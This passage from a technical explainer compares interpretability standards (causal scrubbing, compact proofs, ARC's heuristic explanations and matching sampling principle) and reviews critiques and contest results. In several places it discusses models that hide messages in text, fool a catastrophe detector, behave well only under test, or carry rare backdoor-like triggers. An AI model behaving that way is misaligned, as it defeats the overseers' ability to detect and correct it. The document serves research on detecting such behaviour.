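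Training can also produce an unusual average by selection. Suppose a function's output depends on only 10 input bits, and its 1,024 outputs are effectively random. An average of 49% is ordinary luck and needs no explanation. But if a training process examined a million such functions and kept the one with the highest average, that average would be about 57%. ARC concedes that it can only assert this selection as part of an explanation, because nothing in the function's structure shows it. The assertion still satisfies the stopping rule, because choosing one function in a million takes 20 bits of optimization, which matches the 20 bits of surprise in the average. But someone who sees only the finished weights can't easily verify the assertion, which is another reason for ARC to watch the training.

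### Vaintrob's critique

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC, objected to the foundations of this program in a comment on Hilton's overview of ARC's research. He thought that independence assumptions were worth studying, but that no result justified basing a plan for aligning AI on them. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple computational rules, since one can draw a diagram in which everything follows from such an idea without having shown that anything does.

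Vaintrob liked surprise accounting, but said that it starts from a system someone has already interpreted and measures how good the interpretation is. In his view, it doesn't show that a better theory of independence would lead to the interpretation. That criticism is fair for the circuit example, where every step came from a person noticing a pattern. Vaintrob expected progress to come from ideas suited to particular phenomena and tested on real networks. He asked, for example, what independence assumption would describe the random texture of a cat's fur in a network that generates images, and noted that ARC had no proposal.

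Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said his reply didn't fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the most general of ARC's commitments, but thought the most specific was probably too specific and that ARC had spent too much effort on it. He still preferred a mathematical approach to one built on stories about what a network's parts do, partly because such stories had rarely beaten simpler methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob answered that by this measure Darwin would deserve no credit until his ideas had improved crops. Both saw value in working from small systems, as ARC was already doing with the four-number network.

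In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob withdrew part of his earlier criticism. He had believed that logic and statistics had nothing deep in common and that ARC was forcing them together. A conversation with Aaronson convinced him that the no-coincidence principle connects them. If every surprising property of a circuit has a reason, some reasons will be proofs and others will be statistical, so a complete language for reasons would have to express both. For example, a circuit might always output 0 because one component checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis and the hypothesis is true. Another might output mostly 1s because its last layer contains more ORs than ANDs.

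Vaintrob still had two objections. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof in a given system, so some reasons can never be found. Cryptography can also hide a reason from anyone who inspects the circuit without the secret key. For this reason, he expects heuristic arguments to be of little use against a model that hides messages in ordinary text. ARC accepts that the finished weights could conceal their structure in this way, so it proposes recording the structure as training creates it. Vaintrob would rather see ARC spend less time on such general obstacles and more on experiments with particular systems. In 2026, ARC acknowledged that it did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into an explanation, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

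## The matching sampling principle

Surprise accounting can rank explanations of a network, but it doesn't specify how accurate an estimate of the network's behavior must be. In 2025, ARC chose random sampling, the usual way to measure average behavior, as its first benchmark for accuracy. ARC now aims to estimate the same averages from a network's structure, at least as accurately as sampling and with no more compute. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible, given a short enough explanation of the network. Researchers can test the conjecture on one kind of network at a time, by proving a theorem or by running an estimator and a sampler side by side.

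### Averages that sampling can't measure

ARC wants these estimates for a training scheme built around a detector of catastrophic outputs. An optimizer searches for a distribution of inputs on which the detector fires as often as possible, while training adjusts the model so that the detector fires less. Both steps require estimating the probability of a catastrophic output. If that probability is one in a billion, a million random inputs have a 99.9% chance of producing no catastrophe. The sampling estimate is then 0, and training has nothing to reduce. A model more capable than the detector might learn to fool it, but ARC treats that as a separate problem.

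An estimate that uses the structure of the computation can need far fewer samples than direct sampling. In ARC's example, the detector fires only when three conditions all hold. The developer knows from the structure of the model, the detector and the input distribution that the conditions are independent. Each holds on one input in a million, so the probability that all three hold is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find a single case. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million inputs per condition, or 3 million in total.

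Three million inputs is a bare minimum, because with a million per condition, each condition has a 37% chance of never turning up, and a single miss makes the product 0. With 100 million per condition, the estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth, and the total would still be over three billion times smaller than 10¹⁸. The independence of the conditions matters far more than the sample size. If the first condition always brought about the other two, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Counting each condition separately would not reveal this, since the three counts would be the same whether or not the conditions were independent.

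### The principle and its symbols

Let M be an architecture, θ a setting of its weights and M_θ the resulting network, which turns a random input x of n bits into a number. In ARC's first version of the principle, every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. The estimator takes θ, π and a tolerance ε. At every tolerance it must meet three conditions:

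1. **Time.** G runs in time O((1/ε²) × Time(M_θ)), which is at most a constant multiple of the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. **Error.** (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)]. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging the network's output over 1/ε² random inputs.
3. **Method.** G is mechanistic.

Suppose the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so the variance is 1/4. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has time for about 10,000 forward passes (runs of the network on one input), and its estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average.

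### What "mechanistic" means

ARC explains the third condition with an example. Suppose the explanation gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output and no other information. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because it has outputs for only those 100 inputs and no structural reason to expect similar outputs on the others. For 100-bit inputs, this is less than 10⁻²⁸.

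The answer seems unreasonable, since anyone who saw 100 ones in a row would expect another. ARC agrees that such a run is not an accident. Under the no-coincidence principle, a network that always outputs 1 does so for a structural reason, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has an explanation that gives that reason. Sampling shows only that some reason exists. This matters for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because its behavior on tests doesn't show how it behaves elsewhere.

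ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In 2025 it described a mechanistic estimator as one that deduces the average from the network's structure instead of generalizing from cases. ARC's working rule in 2026 is never to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. The rule also applies to parts of a network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not treat them as correlated in general.

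The rule allows an estimator to choose at random what to examine. ARC's example is the average, over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, of a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. A sampler evaluates the function on m random numbers, adds up the results and divides by m. A mechanistic estimator may evaluate it on the same m numbers, but it presumes that the function averages 0 on the others, so it divides the same sum by 2³⁰. If the presumption is wrong, this estimate can be very inaccurate until an argument corrects it.

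The missing definition is a weakness. Ordinary sampling already meets the other two conditions on average, so what the conjecture adds depends entirely on a word that ARC applies case by case. ARC considers its judgments about the word firm enough to guide research, but a skeptic has no agreed way to show that a proposed estimator breaks the rule.

### Why such an estimator might keep up

ARC's intuition comes from a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple estimate gives 50%. About 10,000 random inputs are enough to detect the difference. If the gap is too large to be chance, it must have a cause. One possible cause is that different gates share inputs. Given an explanation that describes this, the estimator can correct its figure without running the circuit.

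The other possibility is that only the first 10 bits matter and, as in the earlier example, 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The explanation then contains only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator checks the 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that of a sampler using 512 random inputs.

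A factor of four is a modest gain, which shows why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. Some networks contain so much unstructured detail that no method can do much better than checking cases. If an estimator always does at least as well as sampling, ARC expects it to do much better on networks with a lot of structure, and it expects trained networks to have a lot of structure.

The training scheme depends on that further expectation because matching sampling isn't enough for rare events. When an event has a small probability p, the variance in condition 2 is about p. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of p², which meets the condition whenever p is below about ε². With a budget of a million forward passes, an estimator can therefore satisfy the principle by returning 0 for any catastrophe rarer than about one in a million.

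### Explanations that state the answer

The first version of the principle has a loophole. The explanation can be just the network's average output, which the estimator copies. This explanation is very short and meets the limits on time and error, but it doesn't show how the network works.

ARC closes the loophole by asking many questions about the same network. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and a random part x, and the estimator has to give the average over x for a randomly chosen c:

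E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

The same explanation has to work for every context c, because it depends only on the weights. If c has 100 bits, the network has about 10³⁰ averages, one for each context, which is far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the weights. The explanation therefore has to contain information that helps estimate averages it doesn't list. If there were only a few possible contexts, it could list all the averages.

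### Finding the explanation, and what it costs

A developer has to be able to find an explanation to use it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights, where the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. This version requires every T to have an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation, in at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. E runs alongside training and records structure as training adds it to the weights. The limit on error now applies to the average over seeds as well as contexts, so the estimator may be badly wrong for a few seeds.

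If E takes exactly as long as T, finding the explanation doubles the compute needed for training. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers that small if it avoids a catastrophe. The figure is illustrative, since the principle allows any constant multiple and nobody has yet built such an explanation for a large trained network. Each estimate also takes as much compute as 1/ε² forward passes, and the training scheme needs a new estimate whenever the model or the input distribution changes. The compute reported for compact proofs excludes the search for an explanation.

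ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. It argues that a solution to "train and explain" already comes with a guarantee of accuracy, averaged over training runs. A version with verifiable explanations would have to multiply the estimator's time by the number of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, every estimate would take a trillion times as long, and ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible.

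### Estimates for wide random networks

The principle is best developed for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with L hidden layers of n neurons each, drawing the weights independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. Their algorithm uses the weights of one particular network to estimate each output's average over normally distributed inputs, and they average its squared error over many random networks. No explanation is needed here, because random weights have no structure to explain.

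The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation. A researcher picks the highest order K of cumulants to track, and a higher K gives a more accurate estimate but takes more computation. At each nonlinear step, the algorithm replaces the activation function with the first terms of a series of polynomials.

A naive version of this fails because of repeated neurons. Two different neurons in a wide random network have a covariance of only around 1/√n, so the terms the algorithm drops are tiny. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the error from dropping terms that involve it doesn't shrink either. Wu and colleagues fixed this by also expanding powers of the activation function, such as its square, which makes the variances much more accurate. For odd K, they also track one summary number from the next order. The error then falls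 in proportion to 1/nᴷ in wide networks, but it stopped falling with width when they removed both changes.

At K = 2, the algorithm takes about as much compute as n forward passes. With that compute, sampling has a squared error of about 1/n and the algorithm has one of about 1/n². For a width of 256, these errors are 1/256 and 1/65,536, ignoring constants that depend on depth. More generally, Wu and colleagues prove that their best version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time O(n/ε²), whereas sampling takes O(n²/ε²). The theorem assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions, and a squared error no larger than about 1/n². The researchers used ReLU in their main experiments and believe the proof would extend to it.

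They compared the methods by squared error and number of arithmetic operations. On networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was roughly 10 to 100. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

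The algorithm compares somewhat better with sampling on operation count than on running time. It often takes longer than sampling on an actual machine, which ARC attributes to unoptimized code. Depth is a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, so a deeper network would have to be proportionally wider to keep the same bound. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks whose depth grows without limit, or on narrow networks when the required error is very small.

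### Rare events in random networks

For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. They gave sampling and the algorithm about the same number of operations, enough for 5,695 samples. Below a probability of about 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than always guessing 0. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% down to probabilities 100 times lower, or about 2 in a million. The algorithm beat every other method they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

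This is the most direct evidence that mechanistic estimation can measure what sampling can't. But the event lies in the far tail of a smooth, nearly normal distribution, which the algorithm's approximations fit well. A catastrophe in a trained model might come from a rare combination of conditions that hardly affects the rest of the distribution, and tracking a few low-order cumulants could miss it.

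The estimates are differentiable, so researchers can also use them to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16 by lowering a mechanistic estimate of the student's loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates became less reliable as training moved the student away from random weights. Researchers hope that developers could use this method to train a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in any training sample.

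### The estimation contest

ARC worked with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions, on a public contest to improve these methods. Entrants submit a program that takes the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average activation of each neuron. They may use any method, including sampling. The score is the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the compute budget used, and this multiplier cannot fall below a set minimum. Lower scores are better.

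The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling. If their conjecture about depth is right, the lower ratio should help a great deal, although AIcrowd still expects 16 layers to be difficult. At two operations per weight, the budget in both phases allows about 65,000 forward passes.

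Many of the strong Phase 1 entries ran the network on a fixed set of inputs spaced very evenly over a sphere. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one that scored 4.2 times better than plain random sampling. This method isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it infers the average from a set of representative inputs.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, collects the write-ups that entrants posted. The strongest new mechanistic method in its August update came from Team Puffi, who extended the third-order algorithm of Wu and colleagues. At 32 layers, the team reduced that algorithm's error by 77%. They also got about half the error of the fourth-order algorithm at roughly a two-hundredth of its cost. The result was still nearly eight times worse than the evenly spaced inputs on the same networks, and its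 official score was about 2.6 times worse than plain random sampling.

Team Puffi did better by combining the two approaches. They ran the network on evenly spaced inputs, then used a mechanistic estimate of the activations at layer 9 to correct the final average. The correction reduced the error by about 18%, and the entry scored about seven times better than plain sampling. Another entrant proved that, in an idealized version of these networks, no fixed set of 66,048 inputs with positive weights could do noticeably better than the evenly spaced ones. Further gains must therefore come from reducing the computation required or from methods that use the weights of the particular network.

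These figures are provisional. The census is one entrant's summary, written with help from a language model, and entrants reported most of its numbers themselves. AIcrowd had not announced results on unseen networks when it opened Phase 2, which accepts entries until 17 October 2026. Scores alone won't decide all the awards, because ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside prizes for methods that improve its understanding, with a preference for mechanistic ones.

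The Phase 1 results don't refute the matching sampling principle, because a better mechanistic method may exist. But they do bear on a bolder conjecture by Wu and colleagues that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, including clever forms of sampling. They reason that clever sampling gets its advantage by exploiting structure in the network, and a mechanistic estimator could exploit the same structure. At 32 layers, nobody in the census had managed this.

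### Trained networks and real data

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes random networks as part of the base case, since every network starts out with random weights. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights.

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants are the ones that matter. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the explanation would have to identify them. ARC has considered describing the trained weights as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution, which would serve as a kind of compressed description of the weights. ARC doesn't think this idea works as stated. If a network began by scrambling its own weights with a hard-to-reverse function, the useful description might be of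 the scrambled result rather than the original weights.

ARC's first serious work on trained weights studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. The explanation consists of tables of coefficients that describe the network's function as a polynomial, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them in parallel with training. In 2025 ARC was still looking for an efficient way to turn the tables into an estimate. The largest gap in the program is that ARC has no fully understood example, because the principle implies a large advantage over sampling only where a network has structure to explain.

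Weight sharing is another gap. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a pattern in them can repeat and build on itself. ARC expects random recurrent networks to develop interesting structure by chance far more often than random MLPs, and thinks handling recurrent networks might be major progress toward a general solution. Transformers also share weights, applying the same ones to every token.

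The results so far also assume that the input distribution has an exact formula. For real data, ARC proposes to learn the distribution from samples and then reason mechanistically about the network. Suppose inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 0, and the behavior of interest is how often an input exceeds 3. The true rate is 0.13%. A hundred samples have an 87% chance of containing no such input. But they are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.1, and calculating the rate from that estimate gives between about 0.10% and 0.19%.

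The gain in this example comes from knowing that the distribution is normal. For text, which has no such formula, ARC suggests assuming that the inputs come from a generative model with unknown weights. ARC says it has spent very little time on this problem.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) explains in three posts why he became skeptical of the agenda during his year or so at ARC. ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its work. Besides the problem of facts that come from data, Matolcsi saw no plan for ensuring that a search for explanations would find any deception before its compute budget ran out.

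One proposal was to work backward from a catastrophe detector and explain only what affects its output. Matolcsi knew of no method for tracing that influence back into the model. He also pointed out that a model spends much of its training learning to predict text, before anyone has chosen the behaviors that need explaining. An explanation from that stage would have to be general enough for developers to adapt it to any later question.

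He was also unsure how an explanation should treat goals. People explain why a shop has food by saying that competent staff want to stock the shelves, and an account of a model's effects on the world would probably need similar steps. But suppose a security camera always shows a diamond in a vault, and the explanation is that a competent AI wants the camera to show it. That explanation would fit whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera.

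The matching sampling principle came after Matolcsi's time at ARC and changes the problem of the search's limited budget. In 2025, ARC still imagined explaining one particular quantity, so the search had to decide what was worth explaining. ARC now wants a single explanation of everything the model learned, about as long as the weights, that helps with typical questions about the model. The explanation doesn't have to cover unstructured details, because the estimator handles them by spending more compute on each question. A very specific question may need some extra explanation. A single explanation removes the need to divide the budget between topics, but it commits ARC to explaining all of a model's learned structure, which one of its researchers concedes makes the program look much more ambitious.

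The change helps less with Matolcsi's other doubts, which concern the two uses ARC had in mind for explanations. The first was estimating the probability of rare events, where a tiny error in any step can be larger than the probability itself. The results on random networks are encouraging, but they don't involve anything a model has learned. The second was detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, as in the camera case. In 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it was mostly on hold.

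According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave their full plan a 10% to 20% chance of success, and he put it much lower. Those estimates predate the principle and the results on random networks. An ARC researcher who replied to him in 2026 gave no new probability, but said the current answers were bolder and easier to falsify, so ARC should find out sooner whether it is wrong.

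## One small network judged by all three standards

Causal scrubbing, compact proofs and heuristic explanations can lead to very different judgments of the same account of a network. A small invented network, simple enough to work out by hand, shows how the differences arise.

### Sixteen terms that might be noise

Suppose that on every input the network's right answer leads its best wrong answer by

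1 + 0.1 × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₆)

Each r is +1 or −1, depending on the input, and the network is right when the lead is positive. The behavior to explain is the network's accuracy. The proposed explanation is that the constant 1 decides the answer and the r terms are noise.

It takes several negative terms together to cancel the constant. If k of the signs are negative, the lead is 2.6 − 0.2k, which is 0.2 for twelve negative signs, 0 for thirteen and −0.6 for all sixteen. The network is wrong whenever thirteen or more signs are negative, so its accuracy depends on how often that happens.

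Zero ablation can't measure this. It sets every r to 0, so the lead is always 1 and accuracy is 100%. Mean ablation does the same if each sign is positive half the time. Both would give 100% accuracy even for a network whose signs were all negative on half of its inputs.

### What a proof can certify

A proof that uses no facts about the signs must allow for all sixteen being negative on every input. The lead could then always be −0.6, so the proof certifies an accuracy of 0%. This is a small example of the pessimal ablation of Gross and colleagues. With only nine terms, the lowest possible lead would be 0.1, and the same proof would certify 100%. With ten, the lowest lead is exactly 0 and the bound is 0% again, although ten independent fair signs are all negative on only 1 input in 1,024.

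The bound rises if the proof also shows that each sign is positive on exactly half of the inputs, so that the sum of the signs averages 0. The sum is at most −10 on inputs the network gets wrong and at most 16 on the others, so it can average 0 only if the network is right on at least 10 inputs in 26. This certifies an accuracy of at least 38.5%.

Suppose the proof also shows that no two signs are correlated. The sum then has a variance of 16, so by Cantelli's inequality it falls to −10 or below on at most 16/(16 + 100), or 13.8%, of inputs. This raises the certified accuracy to 86.2%. If the proof shows that the signs are fully independent, it can certify the exact accuracy, 98.94%.

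Each of these facts takes more checking than the last. Fairness requires 16 averages, one for each sign, and the absence of correlation requires another 120, one for each pair of signs. Full independence depends on all 65,536 combinations of signs. It has a short proof if the network's structure makes it obvious, for example if each sign copies a different random bit of the input. In a trained network, usually no one knows of such a reason.

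### What the estimate presumes

With no further information, a heuristic estimate treats the signs as independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 65,536 combinations are equally likely. Exactly thirteen signs are negative in 560 of them, fourteen in 120, fifteen in 16 and all sixteen in 1. The network is wrong on these 697 combinations, or 1.06% of the total, so its estimated accuracy is 98.94%.

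The best of the proofs does the same arithmetic, but only after establishing that the signs are independent.

### Two ways to scrub the terms

Under the account, the sixteen terms are unimportant inputs to the step that adds them up, so causal scrubbing by default takes all sixteen from one randomly drawn network input. To use a separate network input for each term, researchers can add sixteen nodes to the interpretation, each with a constant value. All network inputs then give the same value at each of these nodes, so the algorithm draws a new one for each term.

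In this network, the version of the test with one shared input can't fail. The constant is the same on every input and the signs all come from the same other input, so the scrubbed network has the same lead as the intact network has on that other input. Its average accuracy must therefore equal the intact network's, whatever the signs are. The test shows only that it doesn't matter which input the signs come from.

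Scrubbing with separate inputs makes the signs independent. The heuristic estimate is calculated by assuming this independence, so if each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, both methods give an accuracy of 98.94%. Scrubbing also compares the result with the intact network, which the heuristic estimate does not do.

The three versions of the network differ only in how the signs behave. The scrubbed figures are what a very large number of runs would give. The estimates are those made before anyone points out any structure.

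| Signs | True accuracy | Certified | Scrubbed, one input | Scrubbed, separate inputs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and independent | 98.94% | 0% | 98.94% | 98.94% | 98.94% |
| All the same on each input | 50% | 0% | 50% | 98.94% | 98.94% |
| Independent, but a rare trigger makes all negative | 98.84% | 0% | 98.84% | 98.93% | 98.94% |

### Independent signs

If the signs are fair and independent, the estimate is exact and both kinds of scrubbing give the same result. The researcher can reasonably call the r terms noise, although they still outweigh the constant on about one input in 94.

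The certified 0% is also a valid lower bound, so it can be too low but not too high. The facts in the proof don't rule out a network that is always wrong, but that is no evidence that this network is ever wrong. To improve the bound, the researcher has to prove something about the signs of the terms or retrain the network to make the terms smaller. Shrinking each term from 0.1 to 0.06 would be enough, because sixteen of them could then subtract at most 0.96.

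### Signs that all agree

Now suppose all sixteen signs are positive on half of the inputs and negative on the other half. The lead is then either 2.6 or −0.6, so the accuracy is 50%. The account is wrong because the r terms determine the answer.

Each term is still as small as before and, taken alone, equally likely to be positive or negative. The harm comes entirely from their combined effect. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that breaking a model into simple pieces isn't enough, because the pieces must also be unable to "conspire". He had deceptive models in mind, but analyzing terms one at a time fails just as badly when all sixteen share a sign.

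The account passes scrubbing with one shared input, since the accuracy is 50% before and after. With separate inputs the accuracy rises from 50% to 98.94%, which exposes the mistake. A researcher who looked only for a loss of performance would count this as a success. Redwood Research's proposed adversary would catch the mistake by requiring all sixteen terms to come from the same input, which returns the accuracy to 50% and shows that the relationship between the terms matters.

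The estimate stays at 98.94% until someone points out the correlation, and partial corrections can mislead. Suppose a researcher notices that the signs come in eight matching pairs, but not that the pairs match one another. The estimate falls to 96.5%. Noticing four matching groups of four lowers it to 93.75%, and noticing two groups of eight lowers it to 75%. It reaches 50% only when the researcher notices that these two groups also agree. The first eight matches lower the estimate by about 2.5 points and the fifteenth lowers it by 25, so a series of small corrections doesn't show that the estimate is nearly right.

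The form of the correction also matters. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances, and assumes the sum is normally distributed, would still estimate about 73% even after accounting for the perfect correlation between every pair of signs. A normal distribution puts much of its weight near the middle, but this sum is always 16 or −16.

The corrections are more regular for the probability that all sixteen signs are negative. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an output requires k apparently unrelated fair bits to be 1. The default estimate is 2⁻ᵏ, and it doubles when someone shows that two of the bits are almost always equal. For the sixteen signs, the estimate starts at 1 in 65,536 and reaches one half after fifteen doublings.

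Running the network would reveal this error quickly. With a budget of only two inputs, the estimate already fails ARC's benchmark of matching random sampling. Its squared error is 0.24, while averaging the network's outputs on two random inputs gives an expected squared error of 0.125. Surprise accounting also reveals the error. On 1,000 inputs, about 500 of them mispredicted, the independence explanation leaves roughly 3,285 bits of surprise. Specifying that the other fifteen signs match the first takes 15 bits and leaves one bit of surprise per input, for a total of about 1,015 bits.

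The estimate can also be too low. If eight of the signs were always the opposite of the other eight, the sum would always be 0 and the network would never be wrong, but the default estimate would still be 98.94%.

A developer could also make the presumption true by replacing each r in the network with a freshly drawn random sign. The average accuracy would then be 98.94% in every version, and a proof could certify it because the signs would be independent by construction. This would be a large improvement for the network whose signs all agree. But in a real network, randomizing the noise could lower performance, because other computations may use it.

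### A rare trigger

In the last version, one input in 1,000 contains a trigger that turns all sixteen signs negative, and on the other 999 the signs are fair and independent. The trigger lowers the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Scrubbing with separate inputs would in principle reveal the difference, but distinguishing it from chance would take more than 100,000 runs each of the intact and scrubbed networks.

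The trigger matters more if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose an output is catastrophic when the lead falls to −0.6, which requires all sixteen signs to be negative. The behavior is now the probability of a catastrophic output, which is just over 1 in 1,000. A sample of 100 random inputs will contain no such case about 90% of the time. The unadvised estimate is 1 in 65,536, about 66 times too low.

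Tracking covariances would hardly help, because the trigger gives any two signs a correlation of only about 0.001. Measuring so weak a correlation for a single pair would take on the order of a million samples, and the correlations raise the variance of the sum only from 16 to 16.24. The useful argument is that the trigger, a feature present in one input in 1,000, makes every sign negative. Adding 1/1,000 to the small probability that the signs are all negative by chance then gives the correct estimate.

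ARC's benchmark also does little to reveal that the unadvised estimate is wrong by a factor of 66. With a budget of 100 inputs, sampling has about ten times the expected squared error of that estimate, because a single hit would put the sampled rate at 1%. Sampling does better only from around 1,000 inputs.

A proof errs in the opposite direction, by giving an upper bound that is too high. With no facts about the signs, it can't rule out that every input produces a catastrophic output. If it establishes the average of each sign and the correlation of each pair, Cantelli's inequality limits the rate to about 6%, roughly 60 times the true value. The unadvised estimate would therefore wrongly put the rate below 1 in 10,000, and the proof couldn't settle whether it was.

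Scrubbing with one shared input preserves the trigger's effect exactly, so it can't detect the trigger at any sample size. Scrubbing with separate inputs almost eliminates the catastrophic outputs. But the researchers would notice the drop only if they saw some of these outputs in the intact network, and they should expect about two in 2,000 runs.

The example resembles one in Hilton's *Low probability estimation*, where a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. His team tested ways to estimate rare outputs on language models with one to four layers. A method that used the models' internals beat ordinary sampling, but the best black-box methods did better still. One of these was importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to produce the rare output more often and then corrects for this. On the invented network, it would work well if the search found the trigger,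 but otherwise it would have little information to guide it.

### From the example to trained networks

Trained networks are harder to explain than the invented one because their terms are not listed in advance. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For one network with 32 weights, the researchers estimated accuracy roughly as well as sampling does with the same compute. For another, with 432 weights and an accuracy of 95.3%, they worked out approximately what five of its sixteen neurons compute. They have not dealt with the errors in those approximations, which correspond to the r terms, and most of the other neurons are more densely connected. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the 432-weight network.

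An estimate for a single network can also be right by luck. The 98.94% estimate would be, for example, if the effects of several kinds of structure happened to cancel. To guard against this, ARC makes many copies of the network, adds enough noise to their weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averages the method's squared error over the copies.

Causal scrubbing has been easier to try on larger models because it only requires running them. The Redwood Research team also applied its techniques to the sentences about Mary and John that researchers had studied in GPT-2 small, and Shlegeris called the results "mediocre".

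| | Causal scrubbing | Compact proofs | Heuristic explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment of the unexplained part** | Replaces it with its value on other random inputs | Sets it to the values that hurt performance most | Presumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out |
| **Kind of verdict** | A comparison of average performance before and after the swaps | A guaranteed bound | A best estimate, open to revision |
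| **Possible error** | Can pass a wrong account or give a low score to a nearly right one | The bound may be far from the true value, but only on the pessimistic side | Too high or too low, with no limit on how far |
| **Largest model tried** | GPT-2 small, on one task, with mediocre results | A 33-million-parameter language model, with vacuous bounds for the whole model; useful bounds only for very small networks | Random MLPs 256 neurons wide, beating sampling at four hidden layers but not at 32; among trained networks, one with 32 weights roughly matched sampling |
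| **Main cost** | Runs of the network, which can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation | Computation to check the proof, and the work of finding one | Finding the explanation, which ARC hopes will take no more than a constant multiple of the compute used in training |

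## Which alignment claims each standard could support

Someone who calls a model safe or aligned could be making any of several claims. They differ in logical form, and a standard can support a claim only if its results have that form. Four claims cover most of what developers and their critics argue about:

- **Reason.** The model does well on these inputs because it works in this way.
- **Rate.** On a stated distribution of inputs, the probability of a catastrophic output is below p.
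- **Every input.** No input in a stated set produces a catastrophic output.
- **No hidden aim.** The model isn't secretly pursuing a goal that its developers didn't intend.

### Which results have the right form

| Claim | Causal scrubbing | Compact proofs | Heuristic explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reason** | Yes, for the inputs in the dataset | Indirectly, if a short proof based on the account gives a tight bound | Indirectly, if the account leaves little surprise |
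| **Rate** | No | Yes, as an upper bound | Yes, as a best estimate |
| **Every input** | No | Yes | No, only an expected number of exceptions |
| **No hidden aim** | No | No | No, though ARC hopes to get closer |

Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to support claims about why a network behaves as it does. It can't support a claim about how often the network behaves that way, because its only figure for the intact network comes from running that network on samples. Compact proofs can support claims about how often, but not why. A proved accuracy of 95% holds whatever the mechanism is, and knowing the mechanism only helps shorten the proof.

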